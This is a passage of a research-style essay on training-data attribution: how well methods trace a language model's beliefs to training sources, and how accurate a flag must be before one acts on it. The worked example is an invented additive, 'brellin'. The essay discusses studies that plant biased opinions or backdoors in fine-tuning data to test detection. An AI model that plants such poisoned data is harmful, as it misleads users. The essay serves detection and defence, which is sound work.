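A model can learn a real fact from many places, unlike the benchmark's invented facts. Yu and colleagues therefore ran a second test on FTRACE-TREX, a collection of about 1.56 million short training examples drawn from encyclopedia abstracts. Annotations show which examples state each fact.

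The researchers fine-tuned mT5-small, a model with 300 million parameters, and picked 50 facts that it had learned during fine-tuning. The collection contains 11,522 examples that state one of these facts. They used each attribution method to choose the same number of examples to remove, then retrained the model without them, using eight seeds. Models retrained on all the data answered 86% of the 50 questions correctly. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell after each removal. In the "changed" rows, TRAK uses the new loss and EK-FAC uses both changes.

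| Examples removed | Share of the annotated examples removed | Fall on the 50 facts | Fall on other facts of the same kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, standard | 13% | 8 | 4 |
| TRAK, changed | 24% | 40 | 12 |
| EK-FAC, standard | 17% | 30 | 11 |
| EK-FAC, changed | 28% | 46 | 14 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 | 2 |
| All annotated examples | 100% | 9 | 1 |

Text search found most of the training examples that state the facts, but removing the examples it found had little effect on the model. EK-FAC missed 72% of the examples that state the facts, but removing the examples it chose had a much larger effect. An auditor who wants to know which data a belief depends on should therefore prefer EK-FAC.

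The last row matters most to the auditor. After the researchers removed every example known to state a fact, accuracy fell by only 9 points out of 86, so the model still knew roughly nine in ten of the facts it would otherwise have known. It may have learned them from sentences the annotators missed or from its original pretraining, which could have given it partial knowledge, or it may have guessed from similar facts. An auditor who blamed each belief on the documents that state it would have been wrong about nine times in ten. Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to measuring a *base rate* for beliefs, meaning the share that depend on a suspect source before anyone runs an attribution. It covers only 50 encyclopedia facts and one small model, so the rate for claims like brellin's could be very different.

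Removing the examples EK-FAC chose also lowered accuracy by 14 points on other facts of the same kinds, because some of the examples it ranked highly teach the model how to answer a type of question. Removing those examples lowers accuracy on the chosen facts even though the examples aren't specific to any of them. In the brellin case, such an example would be a document that taught the model to answer "yes, it is safe" about additives in general.

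### Planted opinions

Press releases are meant to persuade, so an experiment with planted opinions is in some ways a better comparison. Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary instruction-following examples plus 50 that answer questions about Joe Biden in a subtly negative way. They did the same for abortion. On ten test questions per topic, negative answers rose by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion, so the planted examples together had the intended effect.

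The researchers then ranked the training examples by their influence on the test answers. For Biden, f-INE, their method based on statistical testing, placed just over 60% of the planted examples in the top fifth of the ranking, compared with 44% for LESS, a variant of TracIn.

They report only how many planted examples each method found, but we can work out the number of false alarms from the size of the dataset. The ordinary examples came from the 1,000-example set that *LIMA* (2023) describes. Adding the 50 planted examples makes 1,050, so the top fifth holds 210.

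| | f-INE | LESS | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted examples flagged | 30 of 50 (60%) | 22 of 50 (44%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Ordinary examples flagged | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 188 of 1,000 (19%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Likelihood ratio | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1 |
| Share of flags that are right | 14% | 10% | 5% |

f-INE is therefore 3.3 times as likely to flag a planted example as an ordinary one, but only about one in seven of the examples it flags is planted. Deleting the top fifth would remove 30 planted examples along with 180 ordinary ones, and leave 20 planted ones behind. A stricter cut-off would flag fewer ordinary examples but also miss more planted ones.

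Some of these apparent errors may not be errors. The researchers knew which examples they had planted but not which ones had changed the model. A few of the 20 missed examples may have had no effect, because the model was trained on 49 others like them, and some ordinary examples may have affected how the model answers multiple-choice questions. Only retraining could show which examples had an effect. Even without attribution, a search for "Biden" would probably have found nearly all the planted examples.

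The ratio of 3.3 applies to single training examples, but an auditor who already suspects a whole source can combine the evidence from all its examples. If the 50 planted examples had no influence, we would expect about ten of them in the top fifth. Finding 30 there is about seven standard deviations above that, if we treat the ranks as independent. So attribution can give strong evidence that a group of documents had *some* influence even when it is poor at identifying the individual documents in the group.

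A source can have some influence on a belief without the belief depending on it. To measure a likelihood ratio for beliefs, someone would have to run attributions on many beliefs and then retrain the model to find out which ones depend on the suspect source. None of the experiments described here does this, so 3.3 is a rough substitute for the ratio an auditor needs, and it could be too high or too low.

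### Harder lookalikes and rarer targets

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tests attribution methods in practical uses. In one test, each method had to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples hidden among 10,000 harmless ones. The methods did substantially worse when the harmless data included refusals of toxic requests, which resemble the unsafe examples but contain safe answers. An auditor faces a similar problem if the training data include a newspaper article that quotes the brellin releases to criticise them.

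A flag is also less likely to be right when unsafe examples are rarer. If a method with a likelihood ratio of 3.3 searched a dataset in which one example in 100 was unsafe, only about one flag in 31 would be right. In the Biden experiment, one flag in seven was right at the same likelihood ratio, because harmless examples that could be flagged by mistake made up a smaller share of the data.

Jiao and colleagues also found that no method was best at every task, and that simpler tools, such as a language model that classifies the examples directly, sometimes did as well or better.

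Text search does worse when the wrong documents also contain the right names. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine language models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and altered copies of them. The copies kept an article's subject, style and much of its wording but deleted or changed the facts needed to answer the test questions. Some of the questions were also disguised, for example by wrapping them in a role-play. The best of 11 text-search methods put a right document in its top ten only 37% of the time on average, compared with 52% for a ranking model trained to tell real support from resemblance. The researchers didn't retrain the language models without the documents, so these figures measure how well the methods find support for an answer, which, as FTRACE-TREX shows, can be very different from finding its cause.

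### A test that reports both kinds of error

Few studies report both how often a method blames a source correctly and how often it does so wrongly. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) does, but it tests whether a language model can tell that a passage in its prompt, rather than its training data, influenced its answer. Checking the influence of a passage takes little compute because it only requires asking the question again without the passage, whereas checking the influence of training data requires training another model.

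On a benchmark called FaithEval, an ordinary model credited the passage in 98% of the cases where it had been influential, and in 65% of the cases where it hadn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore just 1.5, so the model's crediting a passage is weak evidence that the passage was influential. After special training, the rates were 86–92% and 21–38%, for a ratio between 2.3 and 4.4. The model lost a few correct attributions but avoided many false ones. A different kind of training, which used only suggestions from users, overcorrected, and the model then credited influential passages just 15% of the time.

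The researchers tried a second benchmark, but a misleading passage had changed the answer in only five to eight cases, too few to estimate an error rate. Anyone measuring error rates for beliefs could have the same problem. If few beliefs depend on the suspect source, even a large and expensive set of retrained models will provide few real dependences to test.

### Random and systematic errors

Some attribution errors are random. They change with the retraining seed, and averaging over several models reduces them. Other errors are systematic, meaning the method makes the same mistake every time.

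The worst failures in the Controlled Attribution Benchmark were systematic. With lookalikes and at least five documents per fact, TRAK's recall was zero for all three seeds. Averaging its scores over more models trained the same way would probably have given the same wrong ranking with greater confidence. But the seeds changed only the order of the training data, so they may understate how much of the error is random.

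An auditor's choice of which layers to analyse can also introduce systematic error. Computing gradients for every layer of a large model takes a lot of compute, so many researchers use only some layers, and earlier work recommended the first ones. In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) corrupted the training data for eight language tasks and used influence scores to find the corrupted examples. They then removed the 30% of examples that scored worst and retrained, with ten seeds for each setting. The middle layers were better than the first ones at finding corrupted examples. Averaging scores over layers could also hide a bad example, because a high score in one layer cancels a low score in another. Combining the layers by rank or by vote often worked better.

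LESS similarly missed one of the planted Biden examples, a wistful story about his childhood that ends by questioning his sincerity. The story's effect showed up at only a few points in training, and LESS averages over training, so it gave the story a score close to zero. f-INE compares whole distributions, so it detected the effect and ranked the story in the top tenth.

Systematic errors are the more dangerous kind for an auditor with a suspect source, because documents from one source tend to be alike. Brellin's press releases are probably all short, formulaic and similar in wording to a consumer's question. A method that overrates short documents will overrate all 40 of them, and one that discounts memorised text will underrate all 40. An auditor who sees all 40 flagged may count them as 40 pieces of evidence when they are closer to one. The calculation for the Biden examples has the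 same weakness, since a shared quirk of style could put 30 of them in the top fifth even if they had no influence on the model's opinions.

The auditor can partly check for this by running the same attribution on a question the releases don't answer, such as whether an unrelated additive is safe. If the brellin releases rank just as highly for that question, the method is responding to their style.

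## How accurate must an attribution be before one acts on it?

The accuracy required depends on what the auditor wants to do. Lowering one's confidence that brellin is safe requires no minimum accuracy, because a weak attribution can lower it slightly, but dropping the belief does require a minimum. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes the same gap between evidence, which comes in degrees, and decisions, where we either act or don't.

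### Lowering one's confidence

Suppose that beliefs like this one are true at rate g when they don't depend on the suspect source, and at rate b when they do. Let d be the probability that this belief depends on the source, given the attribution. Averaging over the two possibilities, as in the earlier example of the drugged puzzle-solver, gives

confidence = (1 − d) × g + d × b = g − (g − b)d

The discount is (g − b)d, the probability of dependence multiplied by how much the dependence would matter. If p is the base rate and L is the likelihood ratio of a flag, Bayes' theorem gives d:

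d / (1 − d) = L × p / (1 − p)

Suppose a model believes that brellin, a new additive with no record of safe use, is safe. In this invented example, 5% of such beliefs depend on a manufacturer's press releases, and 50% of those are true, compared with 95% of the rest. Before running any attribution, the auditor should be about 93% confident that brellin is safe. The table shows how a flag changes that confidence.

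| Likelihood ratio of the flag | Probability of dependence | Confidence that brellin is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 93% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 92% |
| 3.3 | 15% | 88% |
| 9.5 | 33% | 80% |
| 20 | 51% | 72% |
| 100 | 84% | 57% |

The ratio of 3.3, the rough substitute taken earlier from the test with planted opinions, lowers confidence by only about five points. Any ratio above 1 lowers it at least a little, but no ratio lowers it below 50%, because an auditor who was certain of the dependence could still rely on whatever else is known about new additives.

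The auditor should also become slightly more confident when the method doesn't flag the releases. If it catches 60% of real dependences and flags 18% of other beliefs, as in that test, confidence after no flag should be 94%. Someone who discounts flagged beliefs but never becomes more confident in unflagged ones will be underconfident on average.

A proportional discount requires the auditor to know roughly how accurate the method is. Someone who mistook a ratio of 3.3 for 20 would be 72% confident when they should be 88%. This is a practical problem because, according to *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026), people who use these methods can't currently tell how large the attribution error is in a given training run.

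An auditor who is unsure of a method's accuracy should average its possible error rates, not its possible likelihood ratios. Suppose a method catches 60% of dependences, and its false-positive rate is equally likely to be 3% or 18%. The average false-positive rate is 10.5%, so the likelihood ratio is 60/10.5, or 5.7. Starting from even odds, a flag then justifies 85% confidence that the belief is dependent. Averaging the two possible ratios, 20 and 3.3, would give 11.7 and raise the confidence to 92%, which is too high.

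### Relying on the belief or dropping it

A food company that has to decide whether to use brellin can't act on 88% of a belief. It has to either rely on the belief or drop it. Let A be the cost of relying on the belief if it is false, and R the cost of giving it up if it is true. Both costs depend on the decision, and the next section discusses where they come from. If the company's confidence is c, relying on the belief costs (1 − c)A on average and dropping it costs cR. Relying is therefore the better choice when

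(1 − c) × A < c × R, or c > t, where t = A / (A + R)

This way of setting a threshold comes from medicine and machine learning. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer developed it for doctors who must decide on a treatment before they are sure of the diagnosis. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) extended it to the choice between treating a patient, doing nothing and running another test first. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) set out the equivalent rule for classifiers, which is to choose the answer with the lowest expected cost. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) gives Elkan's threshold as the cost of a false positive divided by the combined cost of a false positive and a false negative. If "positive" means that the belief is true, those two costs are A and R respectively.

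None of these works is about training-data attribution, but we can extend their method to it. The company should drop the belief when its confidence is below t:

g − (g − b)d < t

Solving for d gives

d > (g − t) / (g − b), or in odds, d / (1 − d) > (g − t) / (t − b)

The odds of dependence after a flag are L × p / (1 − p), so the flag justifies dropping the belief when

L > [(g − t) / (t − b)] × [(1 − p) / p]

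The first bracket depends on the costs and on how reliable the source is, and the second on how rare dependence is.

Suppose that relying on a false belief about brellin costs the company four times as much as giving up a true one, so A = 4R and t = 0.8. With the same figures as before, the required likelihood ratio is

[(0.95 − 0.8) / (0.8 − 0.5)] × [0.95 / 0.05] = 0.5 × 19 = 9.5

A method that catches 60% of real dependences must therefore flag no more than about 6% of beliefs without one. A flag with a ratio of 3.3 leaves confidence at 88%, so the company should keep relying on the belief. A ratio of 20 lowers confidence to 72%, which is below the threshold, so the company should drop the belief.

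At 72%, brellin is still probably safe. Elkan gives a similar example in which a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one would cost so much.

We can check the result with the original medical formula, as Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, state it. A doctor should treat a patient if the probability of disease is above

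1 / (1 + B/H)

where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. In the brellin case, the "disease" is dependence and the "treatment" is dropping the belief. If the belief depends on the releases, relying on it costs 0.5 × 4R = 2R on average, while dropping it costs 0.5R, so the benefit of dropping it is 1.5R. If the belief doesn't depend on them, relying costs 0.05 × 4R = 0.2R and dropping costs 0.95R, so the harm is 0.75R. The threshold is 1 / (1 + 1.5/0.75), or one in three, which is the probability of dependence after a flag with a ratio of 9.5.

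The company should act even on a flag with a ratio just above the minimum of 9.5, although nearly two out of three such flags are wrong, because mistakenly dropping a belief does half as much harm as correctly dropping one prevents.

### When a flag can't change the decision

The formula for the required ratio works only if t lies between b and g. In an earlier example, brellin was already on sale and 90% of such additives were harmless, so b was 90%. If t is 80%, the company should rely on the belief even if it is certain that the model learned it from the press releases. If t is above g, the company shouldn't rely on the belief even if it is certain that the releases had no effect.

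A flag can also be useless when t does lie between them. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a National Academies Press chapter on medical testing, states that a doctor should order a test only if the result could change what happens to the patient. In its example, an exercise test for coronary artery disease has a likelihood ratio of about 4.7. A patient with typical chest pain has a 90% chance of the disease before the test, 98% after an abnormal result and 76% after a normal one. Most doctors would start treatment at any of these probabilities, so the result wouldn't change their decision. Similarly, the food company doesn't need to run a method with a ratio of 3.3, because it will rely on the belief whether or not the method flags the releases.

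With the figures above, if more than a third of such beliefs depend on the suspect source, the company shouldn't rely on one before attribution. Attribution is then useful when it doesn't flag the belief. Suppose that half of them depend on the source, so that confidence is 72.5% before attribution. If the method that catches 60% of dependences and flags 18% of other beliefs doesn't flag this one, confidence rises to just over 80%, and the company can rely on it. The same method was too weak to justify dropping a belief when dependence was rare.

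### What the formula takes for granted

The calculation assumes that once we know whether the belief depends on the releases, the flag gives no further information about whether the belief is true. This could easily be wrong. Suppose the method still flags 60% of beliefs that depend on the releases overall, but 80% of the false ones and only 40% of the true ones. A flagged belief that depends on the releases would then have a 33% chance of being true instead of 50%, and the required ratio would fall from 9.5 to about 6.

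The opposite is also possible, because repetition can hide a source from attribution. If publicity campaigns repeat false claims more than true ones, the method might detect only 40% of the dependences behind false beliefs and 80% of those behind true ones, and the required ratio would rise to about 21. Researchers would have to count the errors separately for true and false beliefs to find out which case is more realistic, and none of the experiments described so far did this.

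Combining two weak methods may not be enough to reach the minimum, even if both flag the releases. If each has a ratio of 3.3, multiplying the ratios gives 10.9, which would be enough. But *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* warns that multiplying is valid only if the second test's error rates don't depend on the first test's result, and that people seldom check this. Most attribution methods use gradients and tend to make similar mistakes. Suppose that among the beliefs the first method has flagged, the second flags 90% of those that depend on the releases and 70% of those that don't. The second flag then has a ratio of only 1.3, and the combined ratio is about 4.2.

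A method's error rates may also differ between the benchmark and the real case. In the chapter's medical example, a test misses more cases when the disease is at an early stage. A method that finds planted examples in a small fine-tuning dataset may likewise miss more of the press releases in a large pretraining dataset, and the ratio measured on the benchmark would then be too high.

Djulbegovic and colleagues discuss a different mistake, counting the same fact twice. The threshold model requires the losses to be independent of the probabilities. A is the loss from relying on the belief *if it is false*. An auditor who thought "new additives are usually harmless, so this can't do much harm" and halved A would be counting the safety of additives twice, because g and b already include it. In the example, halving A would raise the required ratio from 9.5 to 32.

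They also report that doctors have not used the threshold model widely, because its thresholds often seemed implausibly far from those doctors act on. One explanation is that people don't maximise expected utility, and another is that researchers have applied the model to cases it doesn't fit. An auditor who finds the required ratio absurd should therefore recheck A, R and b before trusting the formula or their own intuition.

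### How the requirement changes

The next table changes one figure at a time and holds the others fixed. The last column gives the highest false-positive rate a method could have if it caught 60% of real dependences.

| Change to the example | Required likelihood ratio | Highest false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (p = 5%, b = 50%, t = 80%) | 9.5 | 6.3% |
| p = 1% | 49.5 | 1.2% |
| p = 10% | 4.5 | 13% |
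| p = 20% | 2.0 | 30% |
| b = 20% | 4.8 | 13% |
| b = 70% | 28.5 | 2.1% |
| b = 80% or more | No ratio is enough | None |
| t = 67% (A = 2R) | 32.3 | 1.9% |
| t = 90% (A = 9R) | 2.4 | 25% |

When dependence is rare, halving the base rate roughly doubles the required ratio. A method with a ratio of 3.3 is good enough only if at least 13% of similar beliefs depend on the suspect source, while a ratio of 20 is enough at 2.4%. In Yu and colleagues' experiment with encyclopedia facts, about one fact in ten depended on the documents known to state it. At that base rate the company would need a ratio of 4.5, so a method with a ratio of 3.3 would not be accurate enough.

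The base rate also matters when a method reports a probability instead of a flag. Suppose researchers tune a method on a benchmark where half the beliefs depend on the suspect source, and the method gives the brellin belief a 77% probability of dependence. Elkan proves a formula for converting such a probability to a new base rate, provided nothing else about the dependent and independent beliefs changes. If only 5% of beliefs like the one about brellin depend on their suspect source, the 77% becomes 15%.

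Ling and Sheng point out that base rates and costs are interchangeable in such decisions, so doubling the base rate of a class has the same effect as doubling the cost of missing it. For the company, doubling the odds of dependence would have the same effect as doubling what it gains by correctly dropping a belief. Companies with different costs can therefore reasonably respond differently to the same flag. A baby-food manufacturer might judge that relying on a false belief is nine times as bad as giving up a true one. It would then need a ratio of only 2.4, so the flag with a ratio of 3.3 would be enough.

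The required ratio is most sensitive to b when b is close to the threshold. Raising b from 70% to 75% doubles the ratio, from 28.5 to 57. In such cases, an auditor may learn more by checking how often the manufacturer's safety claims are true than by running a better attribution method.

### Why no linear datamodeling score can be the cutoff

An auditor can't use a fixed linear datamodeling score (LDS), such as 0.5, as the threshold for acting on an attribution, because the required likelihood ratio in the table ranges from 2 to almost 50, and sometimes no ratio is enough. An LDS measures a method's performance on a benchmark and doesn't account for the base rate, the reliability of the source or the consequences of a wrong decision.

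An LDS doesn't determine the likelihood ratio either, because the ratio also depends on how strong a predicted effect must be before the auditor flags it. For example, Vary and colleagues' EK-FAC result is an LDS of 0.464, which corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.48. Suppose, generously, that the method predicts the effect of removing a suspect source as well as it predicts the effect of removing a random half of the data. Suppose also that the effects are normally distributed, and that only the 5% of beliefs with the largest true effects depend on their source.

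| Predicted effects that count as flags | Dependences caught | Other beliefs flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest 20% | 57% | 18% | 3.1 |
| Strongest 5% | 23% | 4% | 5.7 |
| Strongest 1% | 7% | 0.7% | 9.8 |

The LDS is 0.464 in every row, but only the strictest rule reaches the ratio of 9.5 that the food company needs, and that rule misses 93% of the dependences. The company could act on the few flags it gets, but it could infer almost nothing from the absence of a flag.

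A method's accuracy also depends on which output the auditor measures. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tested several methods on backdoors, which are planted training examples that make a model misbehave when it sees a certain trigger. A simple method that compared gradients had a 44% chance of ranking a planted example above an ordinary one when the researchers measured the model's loss on its explanation, which is worse than guessing. The chance was 73% when they measured the margin between the possible answers instead. An auditor of brellin should therefore probably measure the log-odds of "safe" rather than the loss on a whole paragraph about it.

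Even if a cutoff suited one benchmark, it wouldn't carry over to another. With one seed per subset, retraining noise lowers a true correlation of 0.50 to a measured 0.42 on WikiText-2 and 0.24 on CIFAR-10, so the method would pass a cutoff of 0.4 on the first dataset but fail it on the second.

### Searching many sources for a culprit

So far the auditor has suspected brellin's manufacturer from the start. Suppose instead that the auditor has no suspect and tests 20 unreliable sources, such as trade magazines and company websites. The total chance that the belief depends on one of them is still 5%. For each source, the method detects 60% of dependences and has a false-positive rate of 6.3%, which was just low enough to justify acting on a flag when there was a single suspect.

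If the belief doesn't depend on any of the 20 sources and false positives are independent, the method will flag at least one source 73% of the time, because 1 − 0.937²⁰ is 0.73. If the belief does depend on one of them, the method will flag at least one 88% of the time. Finding at least one flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 and lowers confidence from 93% to 92%, whereas a flag for the single suspect lowered it to 80%.

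To keep the overall false-positive rate at 6.3%, the rate for each source would have to be about 0.3%. The likelihood ratio for each source would then have to be nearly 190, about 20 times as high as for a single suspect. We get almost the same answer from the base rate. If we divide the 5% equally among 20 sources, each has a base rate of 0.25%, and the formula gives a required ratio of about 200.

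An auditor who picks the source with the highest score will always name one, even when none is responsible. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review of ways to identify AI-generated images and video, notes that attribution can go wrong when the true source isn't among the candidates. It recommends that a system decline to answer when it has too little evidence. An auditor should likewise be free to conclude that none of the 20 sources is responsible.

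Statisticians have methods for testing many candidates at once, and researchers already use them for the related problem of finding out which documents a model was trained on. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) does this for the language model OLMo 2. It compares each candidate document's score with the scores of 3,865 documents known not to be in the training data. The p-value is

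p-value = (1 + number of known non-members scoring at least as high) / (1 + number of known non-members)

An auditor could adapt this by repeating the earlier check, which used one unrelated additive, on many unrelated questions. If a source scores at least as high on only three of 1,000 such questions as it does on brellin, its p-value is 4/1,001, or about 0.004. This only roughly estimates the false-positive rate, because it leaves out harder cases, such as a source that discusses brellin at length but didn't teach the model its answer.

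The study then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the flagged documents. With 20 candidates and a limit of 10%, the auditor would rank the sources from smallest p-value to largest and compare the first with a threshold of 0.1 × 1/20, or 0.005, the second with 0.1 × 2/20, or 0.01, and so on. The auditor would then flag the last source whose p-value is within its threshold, along with every source ranked above it. A source with a p-value of 0.004 would be flagged.

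If the belief doesn't depend on any of the sources, the procedure can flag at least one of them in up to 10% of audits. This 10% limit doesn't mean that a flag has a 90% chance of being right. If the method catches about 60% of dependences, a flag has a likelihood ratio of around 6, below the 9.5 the company needs.

*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) makes the procedure more sensitive by multiplying every p-value by the estimated share of candidates that were not in the training data. If half the candidates were in the training data, this halves the p-values, and the procedure can flag more documents. If dependence is as rare as in the brellin example, the adjustment makes almost no difference.

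### Has anyone published a standard?

A search of research preprints found no numerical standard for how accurate an attribution must be before someone acts on it. The search didn't cover law or industry, which may have their own.

The closest thing to an accuracy threshold for acting on an attribution is a pass mark in *Traceprop* (2026), which tests whether a method can identify the source of the data behind a prediction. The researchers set the pass mark before running the test. The method's top-ranked source had to be right at least 10 percentage points more often than a random choice, and at least 5 points more often than the best simple alternative. The method passed on three of four datasets, which included loan applications and criminal records.

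This pass mark is far too low to justify dropping a belief, though it may be reasonable for showing that a method works at all. If exactly one of five equally likely sources is responsible, a random choice is right 20% of the time, and a method could pass by being right just over 30% of the time. With its errors spread evenly, it would name each wrong source about 17% of the time, giving a likelihood ratio of around 1.7.

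*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* argues against any general standard, because a threshold "has meaning only through the action it triggers". Under its approach, a platform could use a sensitive detector to choose images for internal review, but would need stronger evidence to label an image publicly, and still stronger evidence to name a culprit. The three kinds of discounting can be ordered similarly. A reader can adjust their confidence after a weak flag, but an operator needs better evidence to withhold an answer from every user, and a developer usually needs still better evidence to retrain the model.

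In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of how developers should use attribution to choose training data. They want the evidence to be "proportionate to the decision's cost and uncertainty", but give no number. They also point out that removing a document, giving it less weight and changing the whole mix of training data are different interventions, and that an estimate for one doesn't justify another. A developer therefore can't use a likelihood ratio measured by removing documents to decide whether halving the weight of the press releases would be enough.

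Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment on toxic language that shows why a developer needs to do more than flag documents accurately. Zachary Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to find the documents that made a small language model toxic. Removing the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing 50% reduced it by 33%, but made the model 21% worse at predicting ordinary text. The method partly responded to common function words and to odd words in harmless documents. When the researchers instead suppressed small clusters of high-scoring words during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level, with little loss of fluency.

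## What do wrong discounts and missed discounts cost?

Suppose the food company relies on a model's beliefs about 1,000 new additives, and 50 of those beliefs depend on the manufacturers' press releases. The company's attribution method flags 60% of those 50 beliefs and 18% of the other 950, which are about the rates calculated from the test with planted opinions. As before, half of the beliefs that depend on press releases are true, compared with 95% of the rest.

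| | Depends on the releases | Doesn't depend on them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and true | 15 | 162 | 177 |
| Flagged and false | 15 | 9 | 24 |
| Not flagged and true | 10 | 740 | 750 |
| Not flagged and false | 10 | 39 | 49 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The method correctly flags 30 beliefs that depend on the releases, misses 20 and wrongly flags 171 others. If the company discards every flagged belief, it discards about 24 false beliefs and about 177 true ones. Nine of the false ones never depended on the releases, so discarding them is right only by luck.

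Suppose giving up a true belief loses 1 unit and relying on a false one loses 4. Without attribution, the company relies on all 1,000 beliefs and loses 290 units on the 72 or 73 false ones. Dropping the flagged beliefs avoids 94 units of loss but adds 177, which raises the total to 373. A perfect method would have flagged only the 50 real dependences and lowered the total to 215. The company therefore loses more by acting on this method's flags (83 units) than it would gain from a perfect method (75 units). Acting on the flags would break even only if relying on a false belief were about 7.5 times as bad as giving up a true one.

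### False positives cost readers, operators and developers different things

A reader who lowers their confidence from 93% to 88% because of a flag loses very little if the flag is wrong. But a reader who overreacts, treating every flag as proof of dependence, would be only 50% confident in each of the 201 flagged beliefs. They would expect about 100 to be false, when only 24 are, and so would avoid many harmless foods.

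An operator who hedges the flagged answers makes 177 correct answers vaguer for every user who asks. Users also learn very little from the hedges, because about 12% of the hedged answers are false, compared with 6% of the others. Users who notice that hedged answers are usually right may start to ignore the hedges, including the 24 on false answers.

The count is different for a developer who removes the press releases and retrains the model, because a belief that doesn't depend on them will probably survive. The 171 wrongly flagged beliefs should stay mostly as they were, including the nine false ones. Only the 30 beliefs that do depend on the press releases should change, and half of those were true. The main harm from a false positive is the wasted retraining and the loss of whatever else the model had learned from the removed documents.

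### What does removing suspect data do to a model?

Several research groups have trained models with and without suspect data, which they chose by topic, quality or origin rather than by attribution. Their results show what a model loses when such data is removed, but not how well attribution would identify the data to remove.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), who wanted language models to be ignorant of biology that might help someone make a weapon. They had another language model compile a list of 6,178 technical terms, and removed from the training data every document containing at least two of them. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the filtered data and some on the unfiltered data.

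In the developers' tests, the filter caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were targets. That share was probably lower in the actual pretraining data. The filter removed 8.42% of the documents there, while a stricter version, which also required a trained classifier to score some part of the document above 0.5, removed only 0.94%. The developers therefore probably removed several harmless documents for every dangerous one.

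Even so, the model lost little general ability. Its average score fell from 39.7% to 29.9% on two tests of the unwanted knowledge, but only from 56.1% to 55.5% on four general benchmarks. When the researchers used the classifier to spare some documents from removal in the last stage of training, the general average was 57.9%, higher than with no filtering. The released collection has one model per filtering setting, so differences of one or two points could be random variation between training runs. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that removing so much data may change a model in ways that standard benchmarks don't measure.

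*Natural Ungrokking* (2026) gives an example of such a change in a model with 11.5 million parameters, which learns and then loses a grammatical rule about names and pronouns. The paper reports that filtering the training data can make the model lose a rare rule even if no example of that rule is deleted, and that the model's overall loss doesn't reveal this. The model was tiny and the text synthetic, so it's unclear whether the same happens in large models. If it does, a developer who removed the press releases could damage an ability that none of them illustrated.

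Removal also leaves less data to learn from. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied five common filters to 670 million tokens of raw web text, which kept between 2% and 50% of it. Small models did better on the filtered text. With enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the raw text than on any filtered version. They estimate that for a web collection of 240 trillion tokens, reaching that point would take about 2,000 times as much computing as the largest training runs they know of, so they still expect filtering to help when computing is limited.

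Their filters select for things like language and repetition, which have little to do with whether a document is true. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model trained on enough copies of the sentence "The capital of France is Copenhagen" would learn the wrong capital, but they argue that such data is rare on the web. When they searched for documents related to exam questions in four subjects, they found more than ten supporting the right answer for every one contradicting it. Brellin may be different, because its manufacturer may have written most of the published material about it. The case for removing a source is stronger when there are few independent documents to outweigh it.

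Some bad data is useful because it teaches a model to recognise bad data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean text plus varying amounts from 4chan, a web forum known for abusive posts. With more 4chan text, the models produced more toxic language without intervention, but they also represented toxicity more distinctly, which made it easier to suppress. When the researchers steered the models' internal activations away from toxicity, the models trained with some 4chan text became less toxic than those trained without it, and lost less general ability. By analogy, a model trained without press releases may be worse at recognising one when a user pastes it into a conversation.

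O'Brien and colleagues suspect that these results differ from their own because filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. "Brellin is safe" looks like precise knowledge, so removing its source has a reasonable chance of working. A tendency to believe whatever manufacturers say about their products would be much harder to filter out.

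A developer can reduce the damage by removing less of each document. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to stop models from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology, by removing either whole documents or only the medical tokens. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing tokens preserved more knowledge of biology. A developer could likewise remove the sentences that call brellin safe and keep those that describe what it is made from. Rathi and Radford mention choosing data by attribution only as future work.

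Mistaken removals can be hard to undo. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* still lacked much of the unwanted knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens of the relevant science. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went further by training models against medical text during pretraining. A model with 1 billion parameters then needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. This persistence is useful when the knowledge is dangerous, but it also makes it harder to restore sound toxicology that a developer removed by mistake. Developers can quickly reverse "unlearning", which suppresses knowledge after pretraining, so it may be safer when they don't fully trust the attribution.

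### What does a missed dependence cost?

In the count above, the method misses 20 dependences, and 10 of those beliefs are false. Relying on the false ones costs the company 40 units, but it would have paid the same without attribution. A missed dependence does extra harm only if people trust the belief more because it passed the check.

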